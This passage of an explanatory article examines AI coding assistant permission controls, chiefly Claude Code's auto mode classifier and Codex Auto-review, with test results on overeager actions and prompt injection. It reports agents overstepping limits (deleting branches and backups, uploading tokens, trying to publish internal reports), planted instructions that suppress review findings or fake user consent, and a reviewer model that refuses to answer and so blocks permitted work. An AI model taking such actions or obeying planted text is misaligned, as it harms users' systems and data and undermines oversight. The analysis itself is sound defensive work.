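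A user reported the problem to Anthropic in August 2025, but an automated system closed the report the following January because nobody had replied. In April 2026, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* covered a scan of about 46,500 npm packages, in which 33 of the 428 settings files contained live credentials. Lakera, the security company behind the scan, explained the cause in *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, including how a permanent approval saves the exact command.

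Cherny advised developers to use auto mode instead of maintaining rules. When a reader pointed out that auto mode can also save sensitive commands, he called it a "good catch" and said Anthropic was looking for a solution. He also recommended software that scans projects for secrets. That would help, but two widely used scanners both missed 215 of the secrets, according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026).

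The leak is avoidable. Cornelißen reports that of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved the full command by default. Developers whose secrets are already public should replace them before cleaning up the files, because the old secrets may remain in the project's history and in other people's copies of the project.

### Which control stops which harm

The next table compares how well four controls limit three of the harms described earlier, assuming that the assistant has already obeyed the planted text.

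| Harm | Permission prompt | File limit | Network allowlist | Narrower credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted cloud backup | Yes, if someone reads it and refuses | Only if it hides the credential | Only if the cloud provider isn't on the list | Yes, if it can't delete backups |
| Leaked key | Yes, if someone reads it and refuses | Yes, if it hides the key from every tool | Yes, unless the key can leave through an approved site | No, but the thief can do less with it |
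| Suppressed review finding | No | No | No | No |

In the earlier example of the online bookshop, an attacker might plant text instructing the assistant to delete the copies of the shop's database. In Manual mode, the developer would see the command and could refuse it. But if they had already saved a rule allowing every command for their cloud provider, no prompt would appear.

A file limit protects only files on the laptop, so it won't protect the copies, which are stored elsewhere, unless it keeps the assistant from reading the credential needed to delete them. The allowlist probably won't help either, because a developer who uses the assistant to update the shop's website will have approved the cloud provider's address, and deletion requests may go to the same address.

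A credential that can add backups but not delete them is the best protection, whichever tool the assistant uses. That protection fails if the assistant finds a more powerful credential elsewhere, as Cursor did at PocketOS.

File and network limits are more useful against leaked keys. Either one would have stopped GitHub's tester from stealing a token through Copilot. An approval prompt would also have stopped this if the person reading it had noticed the token in the web address. A narrower credential would only have limited the damage after the theft.

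Claude Code can also give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real key. The proxy swaps in the real key only when a command contacts a site the developer has chosen. This protects the key from theft, because a command that contacts any other site can send only the placeholder. It doesn't prevent misuse, since the proxy would still attach the real key to a request to delete a backup on a chosen site.

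None of these controls stops a planted instruction from making the assistant leave a flaw out of its review. In GitInject's test, Claude read the code and posted a comment, as the maintainer wanted, so there was no suspicious command, protected file or outside site to block. The attack would have worked even with a credential that only allowed reading and commenting. Removing the planted CLAUDE.md before the review stopped that attack. A conventional code scanner may also catch the flaw, since it doesn't follow instructions written in English.

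## Claude Code's auto mode: an AI classifier in place of the human approver

Most developers approve almost every permission prompt, and some switch the prompts off. In March 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Code users another choice, auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. In August, Anthropic made it the default on its main subscription plans.

Anthropic built auto mode mainly to stop Claude from going further than its user wanted, which it calls overeager behaviour. Its staff had seen Claude delete remote branches after misreading an instruction, upload an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and try to change the structure of a live database. The classifier should also block harmful actions caused by planted text, because it evaluates each action regardless of what prompted it.

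### What runs without the classifier

Before Claude reads a tool result, a separate check called a probe scans it for planted instructions. The probe covers files, web pages, command output and replies from outside services. If the probe finds something suspicious, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning that Claude should distrust that text and stick to the user's request. Claude may still obey the planted text, so auto mode also checks Claude's actions.

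The harness sends only some of Claude's requested actions to the classifier. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as does anything the user's narrower allow rules cover. Edits to files in the project folder also skip the classifier, because developers can review and undo them through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

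Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one that approves every Python command. Many developers write such rules to avoid permission prompts, but these rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of them is bound to be incomplete.

The exemption for project files saves time, but an assistant that obeyed jqwik's instruction could empty every test file by editing it, and the classifier would never check those edits. Like the other controls, the classifier can't catch a flaw that the assistant leaves out of a code review.

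### How the classifier decides

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, starts with a quick filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows an action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reasons about the same material before making the final decision. Most actions pass the quick filter, so the slower check adds little computation overall.

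Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by its effect rather than the wording of the command. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider what the script does. This avoids a weakness of ordinary permission rules, which a reworded command can bypass. The classifier then compares the action with more than 20 block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups.

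| Purpose of the rules | Examples of what they block |
|---|---|
| Prevent destruction and exfiltration | Mass deletion of cloud storage, overwriting a project's history, sending internal data outside |
| Keep security in place | Disabling logging, installing a key that gives lasting access, changing the assistant's own permissions |
| Keep to trusted code and services | Running code from outside repositories, searching stored credentials for a working token |
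| Protect shared systems | Skipping review of a change, releasing to a live system, altering other people's jobs |

The PocketOS deletion, which relied on a token from an unrelated file, is the kind of action these rules are meant to stop.

A user's request can authorise an action that would otherwise break a rule, but the classifier is supposed to read requests narrowly. A request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. Anthropic has since added rules that no request can override, including one against sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

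By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the remote repositories already set up for the project, so a company has to tell Claude Code about its own storage buckets before Claude can write to them.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An automated job has no user to ask, so it stops.

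Claude can also hand part of a task to a subagent, another copy of the assistant. The subagent treats Claude's instructions as if they came from the user, so a hijacked assistant could make a harmful task look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before Claude hands it over. It also reviews the subagent's actions afterwards, in case planted text hijacked the subagent during the task, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the results.

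### Why the classifier doesn't see tool output

The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. The harness removes all tool output, along with anything Claude wrote to explain itself.

Suppose a developer asks Claude to fix a failing test, and a planted note in the project claims that the developer has agreed to send the project's passwords to a validation service. If Claude follows the note and tries to send them, the classifier receives the request to fix a test and the attempt to send passwords to an unknown address. It doesn't receive the note, so the false claim of consent can't affect its decision. Auto mode also removes Claude's explanations, which prevents a hijacked or overeager assistant from using them to justify its action to the classifier.

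The classifier often can't determine what an action will affect. If a user writes "cancel my job", Claude looks up the running jobs and picks one by its number. The classifier receives the number but not the list, so it can't check whose job it is. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for better protection against planted text.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. Showing it tool output and Claude's messages made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because longer transcripts are harder to judge. When given only the tool calls, it caught the most dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

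This design works only if the user's messages are trustworthy. *Ajar* (2026) describes a test in which researchers got Claude to propose specific tool calls. Auto mode allowed every call when the instruction for it was in the user's message. A developer who pastes in a stranger's prompt could therefore make a harmful action look approved, as in Anthropic's February test with a disguised email. The newer rule against sending secrets outside may stop that theft, but it doesn't cover every harmful request.

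### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before launch. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it let through.

| Test set | Measure | Quick filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
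| 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only the actions that the quick filter flags, so it can allow a flagged action but can't catch one that the filter missed. Adding this check removed most of the unnecessary blocks but more than doubled the number of dangerous actions that got through.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing.

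In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", and the classifier counted this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions to fix such mistakes, but every version it tried made the classifier worse overall.

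None of the three sets directly measured how well auto mode resists planted text. The synthetic exfiltrations come closest because they consist of actions an attacker would want, but they tested the classifier without the probe or a hijacked assistant.

Anthropic said that auto mode was a large improvement on running Claude Code without permission prompts, but arguably worse for someone who checks every action carefully. The case for making it the default therefore depends on how carefully people check actions.

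### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex still works inside its sandbox, and commands that stay there run without review. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a blocked site or change a file elsewhere, a separate agent decides whether to allow it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three, whereas with manual approval it would have asked 720 times.

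The Codex reviewer can read tool output and run its own read-only checks, which Claude Code's classifier can't. The reviewer can therefore look up who owns a job before Codex cancels it, but planted text can also reach the reviewer. OpenAI's testers misled it into approving some commands, and OpenAI warns users not to treat it as a guarantee.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. It missed only 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the share it missed rose to 9.8%. They say most of these misses weren't serious and that they often agreed with the reviewer's judgement. Deletion may be harder to judge than theft because developers often delete things but rarely need to send a password to an outsider.

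These rates don't show whether OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's classifier, since OpenAI used invented overeager actions and Anthropic used real ones.

In July, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access without the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

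### How closely people read the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove users are careless, because if one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, but those users may just prefer a different plan.

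Users' settings are better evidence that they want to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of Codex users had approved every command that starts with "python", and one had permanently allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself without any limits. Without an AI reviewer, these people's commands would often run with no review at all.

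Anthropic also measured approval fatigue in an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Session length made no difference to auto mode.

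Anthropic's figures also show how little the testers would have added to the classifier.

| Outcome | Dangerous commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode blocked it | 137 |
| Only auto mode blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), just six more than auto mode alone.

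However, the testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they couldn't lose a real database or customer through a bad decision. Someone responsible for a live system might read commands more carefully, at least those that mention the system. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic didn't publish how many different dangerous commands it used or how often auto mode blocked harmless ones in the same sessions.

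The experiment is still good evidence that people miss most dangerous prompts when they have to approve dozens in a row. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%, so developers would have to be far more attentive than the testers to match the classifier. Willison agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constant confirmations, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

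### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a model to grade how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

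This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Some developers switch to manual approval for the work that could do the most damage, which would make manual sessions look more harmful even if people checked them well. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm in ordinary use.

In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, the payroll software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its session transcripts contained a block. Gusto and Anthropic both take this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but wrongful blocks could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Someone would have to read the blocked commands to know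 how many were dangerous.

Anthropic gives three examples from its own staff in which the classifier clearly helped. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 machines' worth of shared computing jobs and had queued deletions that would have interrupted training on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone requested read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

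### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It sent Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The harness can collect these facts itself, so the classifier gets some useful context without reading untrusted text.

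Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Including the attacks Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Some of that improvement may come from adjusting the classifier to attacks Anthropic already knew about. But if the old version had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the changes would have left a miss rate of about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to them. Because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, the 7% doesn't measure how often the classifier misses dangerous actions in ordinary work.

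### What no successes in 720 attempts rules out

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluation company, to test attacks that use planted text. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that it didn't show Anthropic and ran each one ten times per model. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

| Product and mode | Model | Attack success rate |
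|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios, and repeats of the same attack tend to end the same way, as they did in GitInject's tests on GitHub. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4%. Counting each scenario once, zero out of 72 is compatible with about 4% of similar scenarios being vulnerable, and an attacker who could try many different approaches might find one of those scenarios.

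The same caution applies to Codex's 42 successes, which could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. Anthropic didn't publish the breakdown.

The test also provides little evidence of what auto mode adds for Claude, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with no prompts and no classifier. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. For Codex, the gap between full access and Auto-review is large enough to show that the mode helped, although the sandbox may account for some of it.

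Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models it tested, so the attacks were new to each of them. Real attackers can adapt their attacks, as researchers did to get past most of 12 published defences.

The comparison between the companies also needs care, because both products used a simple browser connection made by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions, and OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. Anthropic also acknowledges that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results came out. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a Codex update on 5 August introduced safer Auto-review defaults for models that are strong at hacking. The 5.83% was therefore measured on a version that Codex users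 may no longer have.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. He doubted auto mode could protect against a package whose test instructions require installing a second, malicious package, because installing packages before running tests is normal.

In July, the AI Now Institute showed that a hostile code library could lead Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review to run harmful code. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to run his code in up to 80% of attempts when it was asked to summarise a web page. According to the article, Anthropic told him that this was working as designed.

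Opus 5 was one of the models with no failures in Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts. But Rehberger's 80% shows that the 72 scenarios left out at least one kind of attack that works. It isn't an estimate of the average risk, because it comes from one attack that he had developed until it worked.

### Independent tests with vague requests

Researchers without ties to Anthropic have mostly tested auto mode on overeager behaviour. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. Each request had a clear aim but left out some detail, such as which files Claude could delete. The researchers had decided in advance which targets were allowed.

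Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond those targets. Edits to project files, which never reached the classifier, made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When the usual command for a task wasn't available, Claude often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

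These rates are far worse than Anthropic's 17%, but Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their deliberately vague tasks. The result for file edits is a more direct criticism of the design, because a better classifier wouldn't help with actions it never checks.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's coding assistant, Qwen Code. They then added a sentence to each request stating its limits and had each product's reviewer judge the same actions again.

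| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20% to 26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, the researchers found no clear evidence that any of the three reviewers could tell forbidden actions from permitted ones. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asked for old files to be deleted without saying whose, and the reviewer had no way to know that the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own.

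A human approver who made the request knows whose files they meant, and would recognise a colleague's name in the command if they read it. Manual approval therefore has an advantage here that Anthropic's experiment couldn't show, because the commands it used were clearly dangerous.

Replacing Claude Code's reviewer with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't solve the problem. The new reviewer approved just one of the 24 forbidden actions, but only because it refused to answer every time the slower check consulted it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Treating refusals as blocks is the safe choice, but in a separate set of tasks it raised the number of permitted actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

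Stating the limits helped much more. When the assistants repeated all the tasks with the limits included, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the answer key, though, so they were always complete and correct. A developer writing in a hurry might leave something out.

Yang and colleagues also measured how hiding tool output affects a reviewer's decisions. They used a common procedure with several models and stated the limits in each request. The models approved 4% of the forbidden job cancellations when they could see tool output, but 60% when they couldn't, because a job number doesn't reveal who owns the job. The researchers didn't plant any text in the output, so the test doesn't measure the protection Anthropic gets by hiding it.

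Suppose the online bookshop's developer asks Claude to clear out old database copies. The classifier can't determine from this request whether last week's copy counts as old. If the developer asks Claude to delete only copies more than 30 days old, the classifier has a rule to apply, but it still needs each copy's age. It can get the age from a date in the file name, but not from a date that appears only in a list Claude has read.

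Codex had a different weakness. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer correctly classified 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as having little or no authorisation. It blocked all 46 it rated high risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A company that wants its limits obeyed regardless of risk would need a stricter policy.

These tests covered only mistakes made by assistants working for honest users. Yang and colleagues also ran 244 tasks with planted instructions on each product, but none of those instructions led to a recorded forbidden action, so the tests couldn't measure whether the reviewers would stop one. In those tasks, Claude Code's reviewer blocked about 12% of permitted actions, compared with 0.7% for Codex's.

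### Work that people still approve by hand

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each tool call when he works on the company's cloud infrastructure, because the harm from a mistake there could far outweigh the time saved. Manual review makes sense in such cases despite the experiment with the testers, since someone approving a few important commands is less likely to be tired than someone who has already approved 50.

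Other companies restrict what the classifier can approve. Garner Health's platform manager doesn't let it approve messages to other people, such as emails. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and its contents. A deny rule blocks a command every time it matches, but the classifier can give different answers about the same action. When Yang and colleagues tested the classifier on the same 24 forbidden actions on three occasions, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.
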